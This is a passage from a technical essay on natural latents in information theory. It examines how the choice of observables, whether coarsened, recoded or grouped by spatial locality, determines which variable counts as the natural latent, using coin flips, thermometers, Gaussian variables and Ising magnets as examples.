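The majority result of all 1,000 flips shows how loose the bound can get with many groups. A single flip affects the majority only when the other 999 contain exactly 499 heads. This happens with probability 1/1,000, and not knowing the missing flip then leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the weak error is 0.001 bits. Since the flips are independent given the bias, we can reveal them one at a time, as we did with the three shared bits in the previous section. This shows that the uncertainty about the majority, given the bias, is at most the sum of the weak errors, which is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 bit. The majority has only one bit of entropy,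 so the bound is useless. With two blocks of 500, each error is about 0.041 bits and the bound is 0.082 bits.

### How finely to state the bias

The median has a much smaller redundancy error than the exact bias because it is a coarser summary. The second run leaves real doubt about the median only when the share of heads is close to the single boundary at ½. If we divide the possible shares into more ranges, there are more boundaries for the share of heads to fall near. The table shows approximate figures for two runs of 1,000 flips when the latent is the range that contains the first run's share of heads. The redundancy errors are deterministic.

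| Number of equal ranges | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Coarser rounding improves redundancy but worsens mediation. A reply in the discussion of *$500 Bounty Problem* makes this point about the 32 coins. The first binary digit of a coin's label, which roughly records whether the bias is above or below ½, is easy to work out from either run, but the runs are far from independent given that digit alone.

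The best number of ranges depends on the length of the runs. If we keep the median as the latent and make both runs four times as long, the redundancy error halves because the estimates are twice as precise. The mediation error rises by about one bit because the runs now share a finer estimate of the bias, which the median doesn't capture. If we also double the number of ranges each time we quadruple the length of the runs, both errors stay roughly constant. The claim that the bias is a natural latent over two blocks is therefore incomplete without a stated precision for the bias, and the right precision depends on the size of the blocks.

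Making a latent too precise can increase the error, even when the extra digits seem insignificant. Wentworth and Lorell consider replacing the bias of a die with the exact average frequencies in the rolls. For 1,000 coin flips, the replacement is the exact share of heads, which is usually within 0.03 of the bias. But anyone who knows this share and 999 of the flips can work out the last flip by counting. Using the share instead of the bias raises the stochastic weak redundancy error from 0.0007 to 0.72 bits and the mediation error from zero to about 4.9 bits. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes with natural latents tend to come from low-order digits like these.

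### Samples of dogs

Dogs raise the same problem as coin flips. Someone who sees a single dog with three legs can't tell that dogs usually have four, so the general properties of dogs are not a strong redund over individual dogs. They are nearly a weak redund over a large population, since leaving out one dog hardly changes the estimate of those properties. They come much closer to being a strong redund over two separate random samples of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, because each sample gives a good estimate of them. The samples are also nearly independent given those properties, as long as few dogs in one are close relatives of dogs in the other.

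The size of the samples also limits which general properties the latent can include. Suppose one dog in a thousand has three legs. About 37% of random samples of 1,000 dogs would contain no three-legged dogs, so a sample of that size is enough to establish that dogs normally have four legs, but not how rare three-legged dogs are. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, give or take ten, so the latent could include their frequency to within about 10%.

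## Describing each observable in more or less detail

Coarsening an observable never raises a fixed latent's mediation error, and neither does merging two observables. However, coarsening can raise the strong redundancy error, while merging cannot. Adding detail to an observable never lowers the mediation error and can lower the strong redundancy error.

### Better mediation, worse redundancy

Suppose we replace X1 with Y1 = g(X1) and leave Λ and the other observables unchanged. X1 determines Y1, so we can split what X1 tells us about the other observables, given Λ, into what Y1 tells us and what the discarded detail adds:

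I(X1; the others | Λ) = I(Y1; the others | Λ) + I(X1; the others | Λ, Y1).

The mediation error falls by the last term, which is never negative. For redundancy, the corresponding split is

H(Λ | Y1) = H(Λ | X1) + I(Λ; X1 | Y1),

so the error rises by whatever information about Λ was only in the discarded detail. Weak redundancy errors also can't fall, because coarsening any member of a set of observables can only make Λ harder to recover from the set. To coarsen several observables, we repeat the step for each one.

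These results use the deterministic redundancy error. The stochastic error can fall merely because the observables lose information about the latent. If we coarsen every observable to a constant, no observable adds information to another, so every latent has a stochastic error of zero even though the data contain no information about it. The deterministic error is then H(Λ), its maximum.

In the coin example from the previous section, describing each run in less detail lowers the mediation error but raises the redundancy error. When the observables are two full runs of 1,000 flips, the first run's median has a mediation error of 2.94 bits and a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. If we keep only the median of each run, the two medians differ about 1.8% of the time. The redundancy error rises to 0.13 bits because the second run's median predicts the first median less well than the second run's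 full count of heads does. The mediation error falls to zero because the latent is now the whole of the first observable.

An exact natural latent remains natural when we coarsen the observables, provided each coarsened observable still determines it. We can therefore safely discard detail that is private to one observable.

### The largest variable both sides can compute

To test a table for a natural latent, we drew a line between two values whenever they could occur together. This gives the support graph, which Boege (2025) calls the characteristic bipartite graph in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*. The clusters from that test are the graph's connected components.

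The component label is the largest redund. Information theorists call it the Gács–Körner common part, written K here.

K might explain only some of the correlation. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information*, separate the two portions:

I(X1; X2) = H(K) + I(X1; X2 | K).

X1 determines K, so adding K to X1 adds no information, and the chain rule gives I(X1; X2) = I(K; X2) + I(X1; X2 | K). X2 also determines K, so I(K; X2) = H(K). The last term, I(X1; X2 | K), is the unexplained correlation, which is also the mediation error of K. A natural latent must be the largest redund, which is K, so an exact one exists only when the unexplained correlation is zero.

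Allowing some randomness in the latent doesn't avoid this. Boege presents a theorem, the double Markov property, which implies that any latent whose stochastic redundancy errors are both zero is independent of the data given K. Such a latent has no information about the observables beyond what K provides. If the support graph is connected, K is constant, so the latent has no information about the observables.

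### How coarsening can create a natural latent

Coarsening X1 merges some of its values, along with their points in the support graph. All the lines remain, so merging points can join components but can't split one. The new common part is therefore a function of the old one. Salamatian and colleagues prove that this also holds for other ways of processing an observable, such as adding independent noise to it.

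Coarsening therefore can't add anything to the common part. It creates a natural latent only by discarding correlation that the common part did not explain. Suppose u bits of correlation are unexplained before coarsening and none are afterward. The mutual information then falls from H(K) + u to the entropy of the new common part, which is at most H(K), so the loss is at least u bits.

For example, let B be a fair bit, and let N1 and N2 be fair bits that are independent of B and agree with each other 90% of the time. The observables are

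X1 = (B, N1) and X2 = (B, N2).

The support graph has one component for each value of B, so B is the common part. The observables have 1.531 bits of mutual information, and B accounts for 1 bit of it. The other 0.531 bits come from the agreement between N1 and N2, so there is no exact natural latent. If we drop N1 and N2, both observables are just B, which is then an exact natural latent. This reduces the mutual information by 0.531 bits, the smallest reduction that could produce one.

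Dropping N1 alone is also enough. N2 then correlates with nothing in the other observable, so it becomes private noise. But if we drop B from both observables and keep N1 and N2, the common part is constant and the 0.531 bits remain unexplained.

Merging two of the three observables that shared bits in pairs produced a two-bit natural latent, although the separate observables had only a constant in common. Coarsening can't do this, because any exact natural latent it produces is a function of the original common part.

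### How coarsening can destroy one

Suppose X1 and X2 are always the same number, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. Their natural latent is the number, which has two bits of entropy. The table shows what happens when each observable records only which of several sets contains the number.

| X1 records | X2 records | Mutual information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | The number | 2 bits | The number |
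| {1,2} or {3,4} | The number | 1 bit | Which half |
| {1,2} or {3,4} | {1} or {2,3,4} | 0.311 bits | None |
| {1,2} or {3,4} | {1,3} or {2,4} | 0 | Constant |

In the third row, {1,2} can occur with {1} or with {2,3,4}, and {3,4} can occur only with {2,3,4}. These three combinations connect the whole graph, so the common part is constant. The observables still have 0.311 bits of mutual information, because their entropies are 1 and 0.811 bits separately but only 1.5 bits together. There is therefore no exact natural latent. The combination of {3,4} with {1} is impossible, but an impossible combination makes the common part nonconstant only if it splits the graph into separate pieces.

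Further coarsening can restore a natural latent, but only a trivial one in this case. If X2 records nothing, the observables are independent and the latent is a constant.

The same problem can occur with real instruments. Suppose two perfectly accurate thermometers measure the same gas, but one rounds to the nearest degree Celsius and the other to the nearest degree Fahrenheit. A reading of 69°F can occur with either 20°C or 21°C, so these three readings are in the same component. The rounding boundaries coincide only once every 5°C, for example at 22.5°C, which is 72.5°F. The common part is therefore the 5°C band that contains the temperature.

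If the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere within its band, the readings share another 1.95 bits that the band doesn't explain. The Celsius reading is a much better approximate latent than the band, because it mediates exactly and the Fahrenheit reading leaves only 0.38 bits of uncertainty about it. If the Fahrenheit thermometer shows tenths of a degree, that uncertainty falls to 0.06 bits. But the readings then have no exact common part, because a reading of 72.5°F can occur with either 22°C or 23°C.

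### One per cent noise

Noise can have the same effect. In the opening section's example, a fresh random bit replaced one copy of a shared bit 1% of the time. This adds lines to the support graph from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, each with a probability of only 0.0025, and they join its two components. The common part becomes constant, while the mutual information falls only from 1.000 to 0.955 bits. With 10% noise, the mutual information is 0.714 bits and the common part is still constant, because the graph shows only which pairs are possible, not how probable they are.

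*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) similarly notes that two variables can be highly correlated with nothing explicitly in common.

More data does not help if each observation is a new, independent pair of bits. In their survey *Communication for Generating Correlation*, Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe consider two people who each receive one side of a long series of such pairs. The maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation possible between a function of one person's data and a function of the other's, is no higher for the series than for a single pair. With one per cent noise it is 0.99, so if each person computes a fair bit from the whole series, the two bits agree at most 99.5% of the time, which is how often the bits in a single pair agree. Long runs of coin flips helped in the previous section only because every flip depended on the same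 bias.

*Maximum Entropy Function*, a page of dit's software documentation, describes a measure from Salamatian and colleagues that instead tolerates some disagreement. It is the largest entropy that a two-valued function of X1 can have if some two-valued function of X2 leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about that function of X1. For the noisy bit, this measure jumps from 0 to 1 bit when ε reaches 0.045.

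### Is temperature natural only for coarse observers?

In the gas example, each observable is the full microscopic state of a region. Wentworth and Lorell expect chaos to make these states approximately independent given the temperature, as long as the regions are not too close together.

A commenter on an earlier presentation of the theory disagreed. Suppose one side of a closed room is colder than the other, and the air then settles to a single temperature. If physics is deterministic, the air can only be in a state that could have developed from that start. Such states are a small fraction of those with the right temperature and pressure, so someone with unlimited computing power could find additional correlations between the regions. Temperature corresponds to B in the example, and the microscopic details correspond to N1 and N2. Temperature would then be natural only if we discard those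 details.

The objection is even stronger for one gas at two different times. Wentworth and Lorell describe average energy as a natural latent between these states because chaos quickly wipes out all other information. But if physics is deterministic and reversible, the full state of an isolated gas at either time determines the full state at the other. The two observables are then like the two copies of a number from 1 to 4, and their natural latent is the entire microscopic state. Energy can be the natural latent only if the observables describe the gas in less detail.

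#### No one can measure everything

One reply is that temperature is natural only over coarse observables, but all real observers measure coarsely. According to *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator*, even a superintelligence could measure the positions and velocities of molecules only to limited precision. As the molecules collide, their large-scale behaviour comes to depend on digits further and further beyond that limit. The observer's original information still exists, but it is now mostly about how the leading digits relate to the later ones, much like knowing that two coins match without knowing how either landed. Conserved quantities such as energy are an exception, because the gas's motion does not amplify uncertainty about them.

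In a simple model, the state consists of a conserved fair bit C and an endless string of random binary digits. Each time step deletes the first digit and moves the others forward. An observer records C and the first few digits, then does the same again later. The natural latent over the two records is C and any digits that are in both.

| Steps between records | Latent with 10 digits recorded | Latent with 20 digits recorded |
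|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 bits | 21 bits |
| 5 | 6 bits | 16 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit (C alone) | 11 bits |
| 20 | 1 bit (C alone) | 1 bit (C alone) |

A more precise observer has to wait longer, but eventually C is all they can predict about the later record from the earlier one. An observer who recorded every digit would never reach that point, because the earlier record would always determine the entire later one.

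This is a good reason to expect different finite observers to agree on energy once enough time has passed, but it doesn't show that energy is natural over complete descriptions. *Certifying Learned Variables*, a paper in the philosophy of physics, defends a similarly limited claim about variables that a learning system finds. We can rely on such a variable if we have good reason to think that its governing relationship stays the same across an independently specified range of irrelevant variations. The paper leaves open whether a stronger realist interpretation is justified.

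#### Two small regions leave out most of the gas

Another reply allows each region to be described in full. The microscopic correlations may involve the whole gas, so two small regions reveal almost none of them.

Suppose the state of the gas is a list of a million random bits, and the only trace of its past is that the number of 1s must be even. If each observable is half of the list, we can tell from either half whether the other contains an odd number of 1s. The halves therefore share one bit of information, which is their natural latent. But if we leave a single bit out of either half, the halves become independent. Two small regions of the gas are also independent, because they leave out nearly all the bits.

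The past of a real gas would leave many more constraints. When a gas expands freely into twice its volume, its entropy rises by one bit per molecule under the usual coarse measure. Deterministic, reversible motion does not change the uncertainty about the gas's exact state, so the expansion leaves about one bit of constraint per molecule. If the constraints were random, two regions would still be almost independent as long as the rest of the gas held clearly more bits than the number of constraints.

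*Maybe Insensitive Functions* gives a related calculation for a randomly chosen function with a million input bits and one output bit. By this estimate, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits has only about 6 × 10^-16 bits of information about the output.

Real molecules interact locally, so they may not scramble the constraints this thoroughly, especially between neighbouring regions or soon after the gas is disturbed. The reply also fails when the two regions together make up the whole of an isolated gas, because no part of the gas is then left out.

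#### The limit may be in the predictions

The commenter suggested another explanation, that people lack the computing power to track the microscopic correlations. This explanation coarsens the observer's probabilities rather than the observables. Someone who can't work out which states the past allows may treat every state with the right temperature and pressure as equally likely. Under those probabilities, distant regions are nearly independent given the temperature and pressure, even if the observables include every molecule.

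Two observers with this limitation can make the same predictions and have the same natural latent. An observer with unlimited computing power would assign different probabilities to the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell guarantee translation only between agents that make the same predictions, so their guarantee would not cover this observer and a human.

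## Replacing the observables with new variables

Unlike coarsening, recoding keeps all the information in the data and only changes how it is divided into variables, but it can affect natural latents even more. If we can choose the variables freely, we can make any function of the data an exact natural latent. We can also always choose them so that the only natural latent is a constant.

Recoding each observable separately is harmless as long as the new version determines the old one. For example, converting X1 from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves every entropy in the error formulas the same. The problems come from recodings that mix the observables. Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* gives the example of replacing a person's height and weight with their sum and difference.

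### Three bits with many natural latents

Let B, N1 and N2 be fair bits, this time mutually independent, so each of their eight possible states has probability 1/8. Each row of the table below describes these same eight states with two observables that together determine all three bits.

| Observables | Mutual information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| (B, N1) and (B, N2) | 1 bit | B |
| B and (N1, N2) | 0 | Constant |
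| (N1, B) and (N1, N2) | 1 bit | N1 |
| (M, U) and (M, V) | 1 bit | M |

The top row is the opening section's shared-bit example with new names. The second row puts B in one observable and the other two bits in the other, which makes the observables independent. The third row keeps the top row's first observable but replaces B with N1 in the second, so N1 becomes the natural latent and B becomes private noise.

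In the last row, M is the majority value of the three bits. Given M, there are four equally likely possibilities: all three bits agree, or one of the three differs from the other two. The bits U and V number these possibilities from 00 to 11. M, U and V are therefore independent fair bits that determine B, N1 and N2, and M is the natural latent.

The same method works for any yes-or-no question whose answer is yes in exactly four of the eight states. There are 35 ways to divide the states into two sets of four. For each division, we can number the four states in each set with two bits, U and V, then use the answer paired with U as one observable and the answer paired with V as the other. The three bits therefore have at least 35 different one-bit natural latents, depending on which observables we use to describe them.

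### Any function can be a natural latent

An even simpler construction works for any function. Let S be the complete state of some system and let f be any function of it. Take the observables to be

X1 = S and X2 = f(S).

Both observables determine f(S), so f(S) is a redund. Once we know f(S), the second observable is fixed and carries no further information about the first, so f(S) is also a mediator. It is therefore an exact natural latent, as Wentworth and Lorell's existence criterion also implies.

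For example, if the observables are a file and its checksum (a short string calculated from the file to detect copying errors), the natural latent is the checksum, however arbitrary its formula. If the first observable is a die roll, the second could be whether the number is even, whether it is prime, or whether it is a 4. A die roll has 203 functions, including the constant and the roll itself, if we count two functions as the same when each determines the other. Each function is the natural latent over the roll and that function.

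We can't filter out these latents by requiring small errors, because their errors are exactly zero. Suppose we flip a biased coin 1,000 times and let f record whether the 17th and 803rd flips match. If our two observables are the full record of flips and f, the natural latent is f, with no error. The coin's bias, however, has a stochastic redundancy error of half a bit over two blocks of 500 flips. If we compared only the errors, an arbitrary fact about two flips would look more natural than the bias.

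Every function of the state is therefore natural over some observables, so calling a variable natural is uninformative unless we name the observables.

A reader of Wentworth and Lorell raised a similar concern about their opening example. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of only the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are the natural latent over the two pictures. The reader objected that this makes "absolutely arbitrary things" natural latents. Another participant replied that the choice of objects to compare is arbitrary, but the latent is not. If many artists copied Alice's lines and their pictures became popular with a particular group, the same lines would be worth remembering. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a judgment about which objects are worth comparing, which the definition of a natural latent doesn't include.

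### Making correlated variables independent

Recoding the observables can just as easily make a natural latent trivial. If one new observable is S and the other is a constant, they are independent and the natural latent is a constant. The constant observable carries no information, but with continuous variables we can often remove the dependence and keep both observables informative.

Suppose X1 and X2 are standard Gaussian variables (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.8. Their mutual information is

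−½ log2(1 − 0.8²) = 0.737 bits.

We now replace X1 and X2 with their sum and difference. The covariance of X1 + X2 and X1 − X2 is the variance of X1 minus the variance of X2, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new observables share no information. We can still recover X1 as half the sum of the new variables and X2 as half their difference.

If we plot X1 and X2 as the coordinates of a point, taking their sum and difference rotates the axes by 45 degrees and changes the scale. Smaller rotations remove part of the dependence.

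| Angle of turn | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.737 bits |
| 15° | 0.611 bits |
| 30° | 0.265 bits |
| 45° | 0 |

No exact natural latent exists at the first three angles, because correlated Gaussian variables have only constants in common. At 45 degrees, a constant is an exact natural latent.

The reverse is also possible. Spirtes describes two particles whose positions, P1 and P2, are independent standard Gaussian variables, and replaces them with

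C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2.

C and D each have variance 5, and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8. The descriptions of two unrelated particles now share 0.737 bits. If we try to remove this dependence by taking the sum and difference of C and D, we get 3(P1 + P2) and P1 − P2, which are independent but aren't the positions we started with.

Statisticians have known about this ambiguity for decades. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that rotating a set of independent Gaussian variables with equal variances leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so we can't determine from the data which rotation is the original. If the independent variables are not Gaussian and we allow only linear recodings, the data determine them, apart from their order and scale.

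Recodings like these can be ordinary. Suppose the temperature of a room follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and two thermometers each have an independent Gaussian error of about 0.1 degrees. Their readings share 6.1 bits of information. If we instead record the first reading and the difference between the two, the new observables share less than 0.0001 bits. The difference consists only of the thermometers' errors, so almost all the information about the temperature is now in the first observable.

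### A recipe for any continuous distribution

The statistician Murray Rosenblatt published a general version of this procedure in 1952. It turns variables with any continuous joint distribution into independent uniform variables, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

To find the first new variable, U1, we replace each value of X1 with the probability that X1 is no higher than that value. The median becomes 0.5, for example, and a value higher than 90% of the distribution becomes 0.9. This makes U1 uniform. We then do the same for X2, but use its distribution given the value of X1:

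U1 = P[X1 ≤ x1] and U2 = P[X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1].

U2 is uniform whatever the value of X1, so its distribution doesn't depend on X1 or U1. The new variables are therefore independent. To recover the old observables, we find X1 from U1, then X2 from X1 and U2. With more variables, we calculate each one's probability given all the earlier ones.

For the Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.8, X2 given X1 has a mean of 0.8 × X1 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Suppose X1 = 1 and X2 = 1.4. X1 is one standard deviation above its mean, so U1 = 0.841. Given X1 = 1, X2 has a mean of 0.8, so 1.4 is also one standard deviation above this mean and U2 = 0.841. If we instead start with X2, the same point gives 0.919 for X2 and 0.421 for X1. The two orders therefore produce different pairs of independent variables.

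The recipe works only if no single value of X1 has positive probability and, given X1, no single value of X2 does either. Otherwise, the cumulative probabilities jump and the new variables are not uniform. The recipe also requires the joint distribution, which the theory of natural latents assumes is known but a researcher would have to estimate.

Requiring the recoding to be smooth would not rule out the recipe, because for many distributions, including the Gaussian, the recoding and its inverse are both smooth. This is a serious problem for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources, such as the separate voices in recordings of a crowded room, from an unknown mixture. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed how to construct, for any two variables x1 and x2, a function of both that is independent of x1. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018)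 calls the result absurd, because independence alone would let us treat any observed variable as one of the original sources.

Hyvärinen and colleagues review ways to solve this problem with additional information, such as the order of the data in time or another observed variable that affects the sources. These methods look for independent variables, so if we used the resulting variables as our observables, the natural latent would always be a constant.

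### What survives recoding

For discrete data, a property stays the same under every recoding exactly when it depends only on the list of state probabilities. Recoding renames the states without changing their probabilities, so the list stays the same. Conversely, if two distributions have the same list, we can recode one as the other by matching states with equal probability, so any property that recoding doesn't change must be the same for both. Total entropy and the number of possible states therefore stay the same under every recoding, but mutual information can change.

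The fair bit and its noisy copy from the opening section show how much can change when the observables are replaced. The copy is flipped one time in ten, so the four states have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Let F record whether a flip occurred.

| Observables | Mutual information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| The bit and its noisy copy | 0.531 bits | None |
| The bit and F | 0 | Constant |
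| The bit and its noisy copy together; the bit | 1 bit | The bit |
| The bit and its noisy copy together; F | 0.469 bits | F |

The total entropy is 1.469 bits in every row, but the shared information depends on which variables we choose. The bit and its copy share 0.531 bits, which drops to zero when we replace the copy with a variable for whether it was flipped.

The list of state probabilities can still limit what recoding achieves. Suppose four states have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and we describe them with two yes-or-no observables. The mutual information between the observables is 0.006, 0.035 or 0.125 bits, depending on how we assign the states to the four combinations of answers, so no assignment makes them independent.

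The restriction is even stronger for a day of the week chosen at random, because two questions about it can be independent only if one of them always has the same answer. If the answer to one yes-or-no question is yes on a days and the answer to another is yes on b days, independence would require both answers to be yes on ab/7 days, which is never a whole number when a and b are between 1 and 6.

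Continuous distributions have no such protection. We can recode one into another if both have the same number of variables and meet the recipe's conditions. We turn the first into independent uniform variables, then run the recipe for the second in reverse. Two correlated measurements can therefore become two independent ones, or vice versa, without losing information.

Even the number of variables can change if we allow recodings that are not smooth. The decimal digits of a uniform random number are independent, so the digits in odd positions form one uniform number and the digits in even positions form another. The two new numbers are independent and together determine the original.

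### Does copying make these examples illegitimate?

Using S and f(S) as observables puts f(S) in both. This duplication is legitimate because redundancy requires every observable to contain the latent. If two observables have an exact natural latent, the information they duplicate equals the latent's entropy, so a ban on duplication would rule out every natural latent except constants.

A weaker rule could allow recodings only if they don't increase duplication. This would still permit all 35 natural latents in the three-bit example. In each pair of observables, the two entropies add up to four bits, but the pair describes only three bits of data, so it duplicates one bit, as the original pair does.

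A better version of the objection concerns where the copies come from. Two perfect thermometers in separate parts of a gas agree because of the physics of the gas. If someone reads one thermometer and writes the number down twice, the two records agree trivially, because they come from the same reading. The joint distribution is the same in both cases, so the mediation and redundancy errors are too. To tell the cases apart, we need to know how the data were produced.

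Some copies also belong in a good description of the world. In episode 9 of AXRP (2021), an interview about a mathematical theory of causality, Scott Garrabrant says that when one agent is simulating another, we may want the same structure to appear in several places in the causal story. A rule that removed every duplicate would prevent this.

We could instead fix a list of elementary variables and allow only groupings of that list, with each variable in one block. This prevents adding a copy of f(S), but someone still has to choose the list. If it consists of B, a second copy of B, N1 and N2, we can group it so that B is the natural latent. If it contains two copies of N1 and one of B, we can group it so that N1 is the natural latent. Both lists describe the same eight equally likely states.

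### Which variables are mixtures?

Another objection is that C and D are artificial because each mixes the positions of two separate particles. But we can also write the positions as mixtures of C and D:

P1 = (2C − D)/3 and P2 = (2D − C)/3.

The variables in each pair are mixtures of the variables in the other. We can learn from the joint distribution how the pairs are related, but not which one is fundamental. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear causal models in general. "Grue" is an artificial colour term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

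Intervening on the variables does not tell us which ones are real, because which change counts as simple depends on the variables we start with. Suppose P1 = 2 and P2 = 3, so that C = 7 and D = 8. If we move only the first particle, to 0, both C and D change, to 3 and 6. If we change only C, from 7 to 1, both particles must move, to −2 and 5.

Spirtes acknowledges that the particles' separate locations are a reason to prefer their positions, but this appeals to locality, an additional standard. Real interventions can also change mixtures. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which Spirtes describes as having opposite effects on heart attacks. Spirtes notes that a drug could change the total without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. Such a drug would act on the sum alone, even though the sum looks like the artificial variable.

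Others have proposed different standards for choosing variables. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses whether total cholesterol is suitable as a cause, given that an instruction to change it is ambiguous because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol changes. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that we should justify our variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. Both standards could exclude many strange recodings, but they rely on facts about interventions or scientific practice that the joint distribution doesn't contain.

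The three bits show why the probabilities alone can't provide a standard. Swapping B and N1 leaves the probability of every state unchanged. Any test that uses only these probabilities and accepts (B, N1) and (B, N2) as the observables must therefore also accept (N1, B) and (N1, N2). The two sets of observables have different natural latents, so the test can't determine whether B or N1 is the right one.

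We also can't avoid choosing observables by looking for the largest natural latent over all possible observables. If both observables are complete copies of S, the natural latent is S, which is the largest possible and doesn't summarize anything.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest looking for concepts that stay the same over a typical, wide variety of measurements. For example, we can recognize dogs by their faces, fur, barks or genomes. This is a sensible test for a given set of measurements, but no latent could pass it for every recoding. The natural latent over S and a constant is a constant, while the natural latent over two copies of S is S. One reader objected that we already know which few of a dog's countless properties to consider. Someone replied that this choice is indeed a separate degree of freedom, and that they expected robustness to settle much of it. But robustness can only help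 once we have decided which measurements count as typical.

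## Whether space and time supply the right parts

The joint distribution gives no reason to prefer the positions of two particles over mixtures of those positions, but physics might. If every observable had to describe a single region of space and time, we could exclude such mixtures. This is the main reply to the objection that the choice of observables is arbitrary.

### The argument from locality

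We can set out the reply in four steps:

1. Causes act locally. To affect a distant region, an influence must pass through the space between.
2. Observers are local too. Each sensor or limb occupies a small region.
3. The observables should therefore be regions of spacetime.
4. Many choices of well-separated regions give nearly the same natural latent, so the exact choice matters little.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, Wentworth defends the claim about causes by pointing to the light-speed limit. A contributor to an online discussion of natural latents says that dividing spacetime into small "voxels" is partly "forced upon" any observer with localized sensors and actuators. Someone could still cut the world more or less finely, but the contributor expects locality to settle most of what the theory needs. Wentworth and Lorell make the final claim about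 magnets, gases and dogs.

Locality is a reason to expect redundancy. In the interview, Wentworth surrounds a region with nested shells, each a Markov blanket, meaning the inside can affect the outside only through that shell. Information about the region can be lost from one shell to the next but never regained, so whatever is still available far away must have survived each step almost perfectly. Wentworth's 2025 update of *The Plan*, a research agenda for AI alignment, connects this argument to natural latents. Information that travels far, such as the energy of a gas, must be recoverable at many times and places. If it also mediates between those places, it is all the information that travels.

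Showing that different choices of regions agree takes a further argument. Take a pair of regions, R1 and R2, and another pair, S1 and S2, which may overlap the first. Suppose that a third pair, T1 and T2, is far from all of them, and that the lists R1, R2, T1, T2 and S1, S2, T1, T2 each have a natural latent. Each latent remains natural if we keep only T1 and T2, so by uniqueness the two latents are the same variable. The R pair and the S pair therefore share a natural latent. If every error is at most ε, then given either latent, at most 3ε bits of the other remain undetermined.

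The assumption that these lists have natural latents does most of the work, and whether it is true depends on the material.

### When distant parts of a magnet agree

The Ising model represents a magnet as a square grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that each point up or down and tend to align with their four neighbours. Heat disturbs the alignment. Below a critical temperature, most spins in a large grid point the same way, with up and down equally likely. Above that temperature, the grid has no overall direction.

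In the model's exact solution, at 12% below the critical temperature, each spin matches the overall direction 95.6% of the time. Two distant spins agree 91.5% of the time, and two neighbours 93.6%. The overall direction explains all the agreement between distant spins but not quite all of it between neighbours.

Two neighbouring spins have no exact natural latent, because all four combinations of their directions are possible. The overall direction is a poor approximate latent because, although its mediation error is only 0.023 bits, either spin alone leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about it. If we treat every spin in the grid as an observable, the mediation error is about 0.04 bits per spin, or 400 bits for a 100 by 100 grid.

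Distant blocks do much better. As *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* explains, one small chunk gives a confident estimate of the direction in another chunk far away, and apart from this the two chunks are independent. Even a few widely spaced spins from a block are enough:

| Spins observed in the block | Uncertainty about the overall direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 bits |
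| 3 | 0.035 bits |
| 5 | 0.005 bits |

Almost any two large, distant blocks therefore have the overall direction as their natural latent, as the locality argument predicts.

Above the critical temperature, distant blocks are nearly independent, so the natural latent is trivial. A single long row of spins is an example, since it has no overall direction at any temperature above absolute zero. If neighbours in the row agree 90% of the time, their correlation is 0.8, and spins d places apart have a correlation of 0.8^d, so the dependence fades exponentially with distance.

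| Distance between spins | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 bits |
| 5 | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 0.0001 bits |

Comparing blocks instead of single spins makes no difference here, because any influence between two blocks in a row passes through the two end spins that face each other. The blocks therefore share exactly as much information as those two spins do.

The critical temperature is the hardest case for the argument. There, the correlation between distant spins falls so slowly that it only halves when the distance becomes 16 times as large. The grid also looks statistically the same at every scale, so two blocks separated by their own width share about as much information when they are 10,000 spins wide as when they are 100 wide. No fixed number of spins counts as "far apart", so requiring the regions to be well separated doesn't determine which ones to choose.

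### Pistons, antennas and chairs

Unlike the magnet, most of the world is not uniform. Wentworth and Lorell consider two cylinders of gas whose pistons push against each other. Near equilibrium, both gases have the same pressure P, but their temperatures, T1 and T2, can differ. If the three quantities vary independently, the natural latent depends on where the regions are.

| Regions compared | Natural latent |
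|---|---|
| Two regions in the first cylinder | P and T1 |
| Two regions in the second cylinder | P and T2 |
| One region in each cylinder | P |
| Upper half and lower half of the whole apparatus | P, T1 and T2 |
| Two regions in each cylinder, as four observables | None |

If the cylinders lie end to end, a crosswise cut separates the two gases and leaves only the pressure in common. A lengthwise cut puts some of each gas on both sides, so all three quantities are shared. Both cuts need a gap to remove interactions along the boundary. Each half is a single connected region of space under either cut, so locality doesn't favour either cut. Changing the apparatus can also change the latent. If we replace the pistons with a fixed wall that conducts heat, the cylinders share a temperature instead of a pressure.

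In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, raises a similar case in which a house has two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agrees that following the signals in different directions can lead to different abstractions. The *Simpsons* episode is a natural abstraction within one cone of air, much as a gear's speed is localized to the gear.

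#### The chair

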